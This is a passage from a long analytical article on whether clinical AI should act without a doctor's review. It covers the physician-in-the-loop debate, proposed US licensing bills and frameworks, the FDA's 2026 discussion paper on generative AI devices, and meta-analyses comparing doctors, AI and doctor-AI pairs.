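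Their other example is chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone were better than the best teams of humans and computers. This fits their long-run prediction, but for as many as 12 years people may have been able to improve a computer's play even though they could no longer beat it. If medicine goes the same way, teams of doctors and AI could remain the best option for some time after AI overtakes doctors. A chess computer also has complete information about the board, whereas a medical AI may have an incomplete or mistaken patient record.

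A reader commenting on an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad developed this last point, arguing that in most of the studies an expert has already assembled and verified the case, so the doctor has no false information to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one checking whether the record is right. Jolene Ackerson, who once worked as a physician assistant in neurological intensive care, describes something similar in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. More than once, she felt that something was wrong with a patient whose scans and scores showed no change, and she was right to act on it. People tend to remember the hunches that worked, so her account is weak evidence that intuition improves care overall, but it does describe a contribution that a study using written cases can't measure.

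### Deskilling and the 2030 forecast

Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills they no longer practise. Researchers have already documented a decline in skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If a similar decline left the doctor in the example fixing only a quarter of the AI's errors and overturning one in 100 of its correct decisions, the AI error rate below which review stops helping would rise from 1% to about 4%.

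But full autonomy would probably make deskilling worse, since a doctor who never does a task loses the ability faster than one who reviews the AI's work. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI when a power cut or cyberattack disables the computers. Those doctors would need regular practice at tasks the hospital had otherwise handed over to software.

The forecast is more cautious than the rest of the article. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the prediction that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready to be deployed" for real cognitive tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This covers only whether the technology will be ready, not whether hospitals will use it. A few narrow services, such as insulin adjustment, could be enough to make the forecast true. Prasad finds the central claim entirely possible but doubts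 that arguing about the future helps doctors decide what to do in clinic tomorrow.

### What stays with people, and what is missing

The authors leave surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and image-guided procedures to people because robots can't yet do them autonomously. They also make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Emanuel expects empathy and connecting with patients to become a larger part of a doctor's work.

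Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects to dividing medicine up this way. "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" he asked Axios. "I don't think it is." He called medicine an art that AI tools augment. But the five tasks go well beyond performing a test, since they include prescribing and looking after chronic disease for years. And if a diagnostic step isn't the practice of medicine, it could be easier to let software take that step alone, because the AMA's case for requiring a physician would apply only to the remaining steps.

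The AMA makes a stronger point in its framework with the Digital Medicine Society, which Southwick reports keeps physicians responsible for integrating the evidence and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances. The *JAMA* article's evidence compares AI and doctors one task at a time, but an AI that does well at each of five tasks separately may not do well when a mistake in the first carries over into the other four. Trials that follow patients from first complaint to recovery could test this.

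Such trials are hard to run at present, for reasons that Emanuel and his co-authors discuss themselves:

- **Payment.** Insurers have no category for care delivered without a clinician, epocrates reports, although the AMA has billing codes for some autonomous software.
- **Liability.** The rules assume a supervising human. Many states introduced bills in 2026 on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but by mid-year none had passed, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).
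- **Regulation.** In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). One idea in it is to assess such AI in much the way that examiners assess physicians.
- **Training.** Medical schools still prepare students for tasks that the authors expect AI to take over.

Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds back testing in real clinics. But regulators and insurers will understandably want results from real clinics before they write permanent rules. Paying for limited trials could provide those results. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Comments were due on December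 1, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### The authors' financial interests

Two of the four authors stand to gain if health systems accept their conclusion. Neal Khosla has written that Curai's mission was "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and in OpenAI, whose o3 model produced the diagnostic result in the table.

Prasad thinks critics make too much of this, since by his account most essays in *JAMA* are by people who profit from what they recommend. If so, the problem is common, but it could still be harmful. A better reason not to dismiss the article is that its main claims, such as the claim that a doctor's review lowers an AI's accuracy, depend on published studies, which readers can check regardless of who owns shares in OpenAI.

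The interests matter more where the authors had to use judgment, such as in deciding which studies were too old to count and how soon AI would be ready. Those parts of the article most need an independent check.

### When no doctor is available

Another argument for autonomy is that many patients can't see a doctor in time. For them, the alternative to AI is late care or none, so the argument holds even if AI is no better than a doctor. The Cicero Institute, a conservative US think tank, makes this argument in its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which calls shortages and waiting times "present harms, not hypothetical ones". The institute adds that people will use AI for their health whatever legislators do, so the choice is between regulated services and unregulated consumer apps.

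Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rural area has 10,000 patients, of whom 7,000 can see a doctor and 3,000 can't. Serious harm comes to 5 in 1,000 of those who see a doctor and 20 in 1,000 of those who get no care, or 95 people in all. AI acting alone would seriously harm 8 in 1,000, a worse rate than the doctor's. The total would still fall to 59 if only the 3,000 patients without a doctor used it, and to 80 if all 10,000 did.

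So the access argument can justify an AI that is only "economy class", but only for people who would otherwise go without care. It gives no reason to remove the doctor from patients who have one. The argument also depends on how badly people now fare without care, and the Cicero Institute's memo for legislators, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, includes no estimate of this.

Clinicians' main reply is that AI would change the supply of doctors. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident in Maryland, predicts in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* that fewer doctors will choose primary care if hospitals give such visits to AI. Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, fears that hospitals would have another reason not to invest in safe staffing. AFT, a union that represents health workers, has an interest here too, but the concern is reasonable. In the example, losing the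 area's doctors would move the total from 59 towards 80. That is still better than 95, but the advantage would disappear if the AI harmed more than 9.5 patients in 1,000.

Massey also describes a patient whose dementia had advanced further than anyone had recognised. When he saw the patient in person, he realised they had missed several appointments, and he arranged closer follow-up. Someone like that may not be able to use an AI service at all, even where it is the only care available.

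### Bills to make it lawful

No US legislature has yet passed either of the two best-known proposals. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a House bill, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. It had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, and Modern Action still lists the referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

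The Cicero Institute's bill goes much further. It would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company that a state licenses to deliver care through AI. The highest grade of licence would let the AI act fully autonomously, though it could not prescribe controlled substances such as opioids. One class of licence would not require FDA approval, because the bill classifies the AI as a professional service rather than a medical device. The FDA may not accept that distinction.

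A new company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state could limit where it operates or require physicians to confirm a set number of its decisions. It would have to perform at least as well as human clinicians to get a full licence. Private insurers would have to recognise the new providers, which would help fill the payment gap that Emanuel describes.

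Other provisions favour the companies. If the state failed to decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 if it needed an ethics review, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the requirements. That licence would last up to 90 days while the state decided. Any rule that materially restricted what the AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member board appointed by the governor. Only four members would have to be clinicians. Another four would be experts in fields such as health technology, AI or ethics, and those four could block any such rule by voting together.

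One clause addresses the access argument. It would let patients who can't get timely care from a suitable human clinician use the service during the provisional period, even if they live outside the permitted area. But a licensed physician would have to refer them or attest to their need, so the patients with the least access to doctors would still have to find one before they could use the service.

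Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced versions of the bill in 2026, but neither passed (Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). At an Iowa hearing in March, a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute was the only speaker in favour, and a lobbyist for independent physicians argued that a trained human should serve as a safety check while the models are so new (Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). The institute posted a revised version on September 25. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has also posted the proposal as a draft (ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*). Montana's nurses expect their state could be next.

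Utah's draft law for 2027 would put more of the legal risk on the companies than the Cicero bill, which caps damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses during the provisional period. Nonalgorithmic reports that whoever controls an AI that acts before a clinician's review could face a malpractice claim under Utah's draft, as a healthcare provider would, and that a patient could recover the full amount from any one of the controllers. Such systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which could not waive malpractice liability.

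## The case for granting autonomy one task at a time

In April 2026, a few months before Emanuel argued against Wachter in *JAMA*, the two published a proposal in the same journal with Alon Bergman, a colleague of Emanuel's at the University of Pennsylvania. They suggested that the US license clinical AI roughly as it licenses doctors. An AI system would gain autonomy for one defined job by passing exams and then working under supervision, and it could later lose that autonomy.

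On this intermediate view, a regulator can leave open whether AI is ready to practise medicine and decide only whether a particular system is ready to, say, renew lisinopril for patients in stable health. The regulator can reverse that decision if results get worse.

### What the licence would cover

The proposal is for AI that makes decisions about care "independently, without per-case clinician review", according to the summary by Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Bergman illustrated it for Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, with a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI there would go through four stages:

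1. It takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams, and has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It sees a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases, much as a new doctor works under supervision in residency.
3. It gets a licence for a defined scope in that clinic. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
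4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it, and monitoring continues throughout.

Bergman wants Congress to create the regulator, an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, and to fund it through fees on developers. Its certificates would bind the states. States would still make rules on supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage, but Bergman advises them against certifying clinical competence themselves, which the Cicero Institute's bill would have them do. Hospitals and clinics would have to test each system on their own patients, report harm, and retire systems that no longer perform well.

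This outline is weakest on how a system would lose its licence. The licence would expire, but Bergman did not give Penn LDI an error rate or event that would end it early. This omission matters more for software than for doctors, because a faulty update could reach hundreds of clinics in one night, and the next renewal might be 18 months away.

If the rural clinic has no doctors, nobody there can review the AI's cases during the supervised stage or take the patients the AI hands over. Doctors elsewhere could do both by video, but the clinic would still depend on the supply of doctors, though less than before.

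Bergman wants autonomous AI because there are too few clinicians. He told Penn LDI that using AI to stretch existing clinicians helps, but only to a point, and that pushing more patients through can worsen burnout. He calls autonomous AI "the only path that actually expands capacity". Taken literally, this is too strong, since a doctor who sees 30 patients a day with AI instead of 20 without it has expanded capacity by half. It is much closer to the truth for his rural clinic, which has no doctors for AI to assist.

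Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) described an earlier version of the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. By then the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman and colleagues saw language models as a challenge to that way of regulating, and proposed treating such AI more like an advanced practitioner, a category that includes nurse practitioners. In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called this a "clever thought experiment". Within a year, the FDA was asking for comments on a similar idea.

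### How Wachter and Emanuel can support the same licence

Wachter still expects AI alone to be medicine's "economy class", while Emanuel still expects AI alone to overtake doctors who use AI. Both can support the same licence, because it certifies that an AI system is good enough at a task, and they disagree about whether adding a doctor would improve the results.

As a hypothetical example, if the median doctor made a harmful error in 10 of every 1,000 visits and an AI system made one in 8 of every 1,000, Wachter and Emanuel could both support licensing the system. Wachter would expect a doctor using it to lower the rate to perhaps 5 per 1,000, while Emanuel would expect the doctor to raise it to 9.

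If Wachter's forecast is right, the licence risks letting insurers and poor districts settle for 8 when 5 is available. If Emanuel's is right, patients who pay extra for a doctor would be buying worse care. The supervised stage could help to show which forecast is right, since it would produce a record of what the AI proposed, what the reviewing clinician changed, and what happened to the patient.

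### The FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not a rule or guidance, even in draft form, and no company has to follow it. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019, the key guidance took several years.

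The paper classifies what a device does by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four degrees of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe. "Supervision" appears to cover both a doctor who approves each prescription and one who only watches, which the five-level gradient distinguishes.

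Here are three functions based on the FDA's examples, with the likely harms added:

| Function | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Directs the patient to act | Severe, such as an untreated heart attack |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Fully autonomous | More limited, usually side effects |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Fully autonomous | Severe, such as a fatal bleed |

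The stroke treatment is the riskiest because it is at the far end of both axes. The other two are harder to rank, because the antibiotic software acts more independently but the chest-pain software can do more damage.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in medical-device regulation, suggests comparing them by likening the axes to the standard risk calculation for devices, in which independence affects the probability of harm and the other axis gives its severity. Suppose both systems are wrong once in 100 uses, so each makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 uses. Of the 1,000 patients who get wrong advice about chest pain, half ignore it and one in 50 of the rest comes to serious harm, which makes ten people. All 1,000 wrong antibiotic prescriptions take effect, but only one in 1,000 does serious harm, which makes one person. With these invented figures, the software that only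 gives advice is ten times as dangerous as the software that prescribes.

The FDA seems to recognize this. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, explains that adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not make the FDA treat it as less directive. The FDA would also judge a chatbot on whole conversations, since a conversation that begins with general information can end with the chatbot telling the patient what to do. The agency would treat both sending everybody to hospital and reassuring everybody as failures.

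### From exam to monitoring

The FDA's plan for testing devices resembles the licensure framework, which it cites. Ordinary software takes a limited range of inputs, so a manufacturer can test a representative sample. With generative AI, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the plan, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA is considering testing competence instead, as medical schools do because they can't test students on every patient they will meet.

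The first step is benchmarking, which means testing the device on large sets of cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, flagging uncertainty, calculating doses for patients with weak kidneys, and giving consistent answers when someone words a question differently. For AI that carries out several steps by itself, testers would also check that it stops for a human before doing anything irreversible. They would test the finished product, with all its settings and safeguards, because the underlying language model may behave differently without them.

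The second step, clinical confirmation, brings in real or realistic patients. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' records
- "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output
- conversations with trained actors
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial

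Riskier functions would need stronger evidence, and not every device would need a prospective study.

The pass mark might be the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a median clinician. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes a further suggestion to test the clinician and device together if they will work together, and the device alone if it will act alone. This is sensible, but an advisory tool could then pass because of the skill of the doctors using it. The company would need new evidence before letting the tool act without them.

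After release, manufacturers would periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This is probably the paper's most important question for task-by-task autonomy, because someone must keep collecting results to justify giving a system more autonomy, and must act on those results to withdraw it.

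### What the comments disputed

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One dispute is over who should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want it to be the companies, because they are best placed to evaluate their own products. The FDA's paper also gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring.

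Bergman would put more of the responsibility on hospitals, and the sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of patients at one hospital shows why. A maker's average can hide poor results at a particular hospital, and only the hospital can easily see its own patients' outcomes. But a small clinic can't evaluate a language model by itself. It would be reasonable for the maker to prove the system works and pay for monitoring, and for the clinic to report outcomes and switch the system off if they are bad.

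The AMA's call for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation fits the two axes easily, but its position on licensing is less accommodating. In June its delegates resolved to study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), and in November the AMA opposed licensing AI as a physician. Bergman's licence would cover much less than a physician's, but it would still let AI decide cases that no doctor reviews, contrary to the AMA's general rule that a qualified human stay in the loop.

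Businesses broadly like the axes but worry about how regulators might use them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place the same product differently on the axes. It also warns that sudden jumps in requirements would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. Some appear to do so already. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

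The Chamber also disagrees with the FDA about patient-facing devices. The FDA is considering whether to rate them as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment differs greatly from one that tells them to change their medicine today. Both points are sound, and the two axes can account for both if the FDA looks at what the patient is likely to do next.

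The Chamber's position on testing is closer to the one-task-at-a-time view than the FDA's. The Chamber objects to "competency" as too general and wants evaluators to identify the specific tasks a system performs reliably. This helps companies because a narrow claim is cheaper to prove, and it also helps patients if the company is allowed to sell the product only for those tasks.

Innolitics strongly favours requiring less evidence before release in exchange for more evidence after it. It argues that a study before release captures one version of a product with one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics, which sells companies help with regulation, admits that the change would save them money. It doesn't mention that monitoring finds a harmful failure only after it has started to affect patients. Lenz doubts that the trade will happen, because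 the FDA has offered it for other devices and been reluctant to follow through.

### Writing down the limits

Before anyone can grant autonomy for a task, or later withdraw it, someone has to write down what the task is and why the software is safe enough to do it. An automation scope of practice sets written limits on which decisions the software may make alone, for which patients and in which settings, and specifies when it must hand over to a person. For lisinopril, it might include the clinic's conditions for automatic renewal and also exclude anyone who is pregnant or has a new symptom.

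An autonomy safety case is the argument that the software is safe enough within that scope. Engineers use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and railways. Each includes a specific claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, and should also include what would invalidate the case. For the renewals, the claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 causes serious harm. One assumption might be that medication lists are up to date, and the clinic might agree to stop automatic renewals after two serious errors in a month.

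Supporting such a claim takes thousands of cases. If reviewers check a run of cases and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about three divided by the number of cases. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 renewals with no serious error, or about 4,700 with one.

A company can make all this easier by giving the language model less to do. Innolitics describes a product by UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which the model talks to the patient but a fixed protocol of ordinary rules determines the action. Yet after the discussion paper came out, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA hadn't authorised any device that uses generative AI. Perhaps the department was classifying UpDoc's product by its fixed protocol.

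### Exams, updates and untidy patients

A common objection is that exams may not predict performance in practice. A person who passes a medical exam has usually also learned to notice that a patient looks ill, or that the chart belongs to someone else, so examiners needn't test for these abilities. An AI system can pass without them. Digital Health Insights notes that an early version of ChatGPT had passed the US licensing exam by 2023. The exam therefore probably won't exclude many current models. Test questions may also have leaked into a model's training data.

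Both Bergman and the FDA, however, would follow the exam with work on real or realistic cases. This helps, but some of the methods have gaps. In shadow deployment, for example, the software can't ask the patient its own questions, so testers learn little about how well it takes a history. Actors can answer its questions, but they know their symptoms and follow a script.

Model updates raise a harder problem, because past evidence was about a different version. A clinic that handles 250 renewals a month, with a model that its supplier updates every three months, can check only 750 cases per version. Even if it finds no serious errors, it can conclude only that their rate is probably below one in 250. If every update made the earlier evidence irrelevant, the clinic could never show by itself that the rate was probably below one in 1,000.

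Forty such clinics could pool 30,000 cases per version, which is enough for the common claim, and each could run a smaller local check. The FDA is also considering plans that list in advance the changes a company may make without a new application. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency wants advice on detecting changes that an outside supplier makes to the underlying model. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that companies rerun tests every night to catch unannounced changes. These steps would not restore all the lost evidence, because repeated benchmarks detect only the kinds of failure someone thought to test for. But a clinic could keep the old version until the new one had matched it in shadow deployment.

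The last objection is that patients' needs don't divide neatly into single tasks. One AI system might have a licence to renew lisinopril and another to recommend painkillers. Each could follow its own rules correctly, and the cleaner with the bad knee would still end up taking both lisinopril and ibuprofen, with her potassium rising. A renewal request can also turn into a conversation about dizziness, and then about whether she can afford to miss work.

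Regulators could define the limits by patient rather than by task, excluding anyone who takes an interacting drug or mentions a new symptom. The FDA's benchmarks would test whether a device keeps to such limits, and a device would also score lower for refusing cases it should handle. Careful limits exclude many people. For example, if five criteria each independently exclude a tenth of patients, only about 590 of every 1,000 qualify. More would qualify in practice, because the same sick patients tend to fail several criteria. Those patients also most need a doctor. In Bergman's rural clinic they would have to rely on one working remotely, though that doctor would no longer spend time on the 590 who qualify.

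## Does a doctor's review improve the AI's answer?

Before the recent advances in AI, Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, the study of how information systems serve medicine. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) restates it as the claim that a person working in partnership with an information resource outperforms the same person working without it. Despite its name, the theorem is an unproven rule of thumb that can fail.

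The theorem covers only whether a person using a computer outperforms the same person unaided, not whether the pair outperforms the computer alone. Suppose a doctor scores 70% unaided, an AI scores 90%, and the doctor using the AI scores 80%. The theorem holds, but patients would get better answers from the AI alone. The safety argument for requiring a doctor's approval therefore depends on a stronger claim, that the doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone.

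### The break-even condition

As the earlier example of a doctor reviewing 10,000 AI decisions showed, review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In an average case, review removes *c* × *e* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). The condition is therefore

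*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

If a doctor fixes 40% of the AI's errors and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the limit on *f* is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 4.4%. In 10,000 cases she fixes 400 errors, so her review lowers accuracy if she spoils more than 400 of the 9,000 correct answers. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, she fixes 80 errors and can spoil at most 80 of the 9,800 correct answers before accuracy falls, a limit of about 0.8%. The errors that a better AI still makes are probably also harder to spot, which would lower *c* and reduce the limit further.

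Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a result about yes-or-no decisions made by a doctor and an AI together. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the doctor and that the pair never rejects an answer on which both agree. Under these assumptions, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI. A hospital could check this with fairly little work, because it would need to establish the right answer only for those cases.

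Counting all errors equally can lead to the wrong conclusion about review, however. If the errors a reviewer fixes are on average *h* times as harmful as those she adds, review reduces harm as long as she adds fewer than *h* errors for each one she fixes. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases and the doctor wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. She fixes 80 errors and adds 196, so the total number of errors rises, but review still reduces harm if *h* is above about 2.5. It could easily be that high if the errors she fixes are lisinopril renewals for people with dangerously high potassium and the errors she adds are needless blood tests.

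A doctor's review can also reduce the number of errors and still do net harm. With an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, the same doctor fixes 400 errors and adds 180. Her review would harm patients overall if most of the errors she fixed were needless blood tests and most of those she added were cancelled prescriptions that patients needed.

At two minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases takes the doctor about 333 hours, or an hour and a half for each of the net 220 errors her review removes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise researchers for treating complementarity as a gold standard even though it measures neither the size of the gain nor the resources needed for it. They add that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve complementarity just by performing less badly together than either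 does alone.

### Who is better to begin with

The meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite as evidence against review is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

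Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64, as the fundamental theorem predicts, but on average they did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Pairs beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

A hospital considering autonomy needs to know only whether a doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone, which is an easier standard than outperforming the better of the two. In the supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pairs outperformed AI alone by 0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.62), so the advantage could be due to chance. About a third of the results came from experiments in which the AI performed worse than the people, and an AI like that would not be considered for autonomy. For an AI good enough to be considered, the deficit of 0.54 is more relevant.

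Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show how the split can arise. In each task, participants had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

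Tasks involving hotel reviews and birds differ from medical work. Doctors took part in some of the 106 experiments, but others used students or people doing online piecework, and much of the AI was simpler than a language model. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth keeping a person who prevents rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

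The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, while the researchers checked small samples. Across 420 papers, the pattern was the same. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved the AI's answer.

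### Doctors and language models

The best-known medical trial, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it barely improved the physicians' scores.

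One explanation was inexperience, since about a third of the participants had never used generative AI. Several of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for doctors and AI to work together. Their trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 physicians the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 82% if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

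The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference from the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of about ten points. The better design clearly helped the doctors and closed most of the gap found in the 2024 trial, but there is still no sign that their review improved the AI's answers.

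Two other studies tested harder cases. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, used 82 reports of uncommon hormonal disorders and an AI called PULSE, which also searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after seeing PULSE's. All five improved but still did worse than PULSE.

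The most demanding test was in *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a system that combines the reasoning of several language models. The system had to flag a possible rare disease at the first visit, diagnose it, choose a treatment and predict the outcome. It was right at every stage for 21.3% of 371 patients with rare diseases. The rate for the study's 23 physicians was 10.0% with the system's help and 0.8% without it.

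| Study | Measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 GPT-4 trial | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average score | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 35% on average | 48% to 56% | 57% |
| RareLens | Right at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The order is the same in every row, but at the first visit, RareLens alone and the doctors who used it made almost the same number of errors once false alarms are counted. RareLens alone recognised about 291 of the 371 patients with rare diseases, while doctors recognised about 211 with its help and 137 without. The accuracy figures imply that RareLens wrongly flagged at least 140 of the 916 patients without a rare disease, while unaided doctors wrongly flagged at most 70, and using RareLens barely changed the doctors' rate. Compared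 with RareLens alone, doctors who used it missed about 80 more patients with rare diseases and raised about 70 fewer false alarms.

Rare diseases are also much less common in an ordinary clinic than in this test. If 4% of 10,000 patients had one, then at the same rates RareLens alone would find about 86 more ill patients than doctors using it, but would also raise at least 700 more false alarms. The doctors' caution was probably a mistake if a false alarm leads to a cheap blood test, but may not have been if it leads to months of specialist appointments.

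Pooling the medical evidence has added little precision so far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Their estimate for diagnostic accuracy rests on only two of these and is compatible with almost any effect. Another estimate, for combined scores on diagnosis and management, also rests on two studies. It puts doctors with AI 4.88 percentage points ahead of doctors alone, but the predicted range for a new setting runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a doctor did not consistently improve on the AI's performance.

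*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a larger analysis by Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers 52 studies of many kinds of AI in clinical settings. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician using AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Working with AI can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as speed. In a randomised study described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, people working with AI to find cancer patients suitable for trials were as accurate as people reading the charts by hand, and much faster.

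Complementarity sometimes occurs in medicine. Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven clinical studies, and in three of them doctors and AI together outperformed either alone. In two of those three, which involved videos of the bowel, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. The third had the largest gain, nine percentage points, but included only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were not right often enough for the pair to outperform it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap".

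These results give some support to the AMA's rule that the human in the loop must be able to do the task well without AI. A doctor who is better than the AI will probably improve its answers. But the rule requires only a licensed physician with the right training, and many such physicians took part in the studies where the AI was better.

### Why the pair falls short

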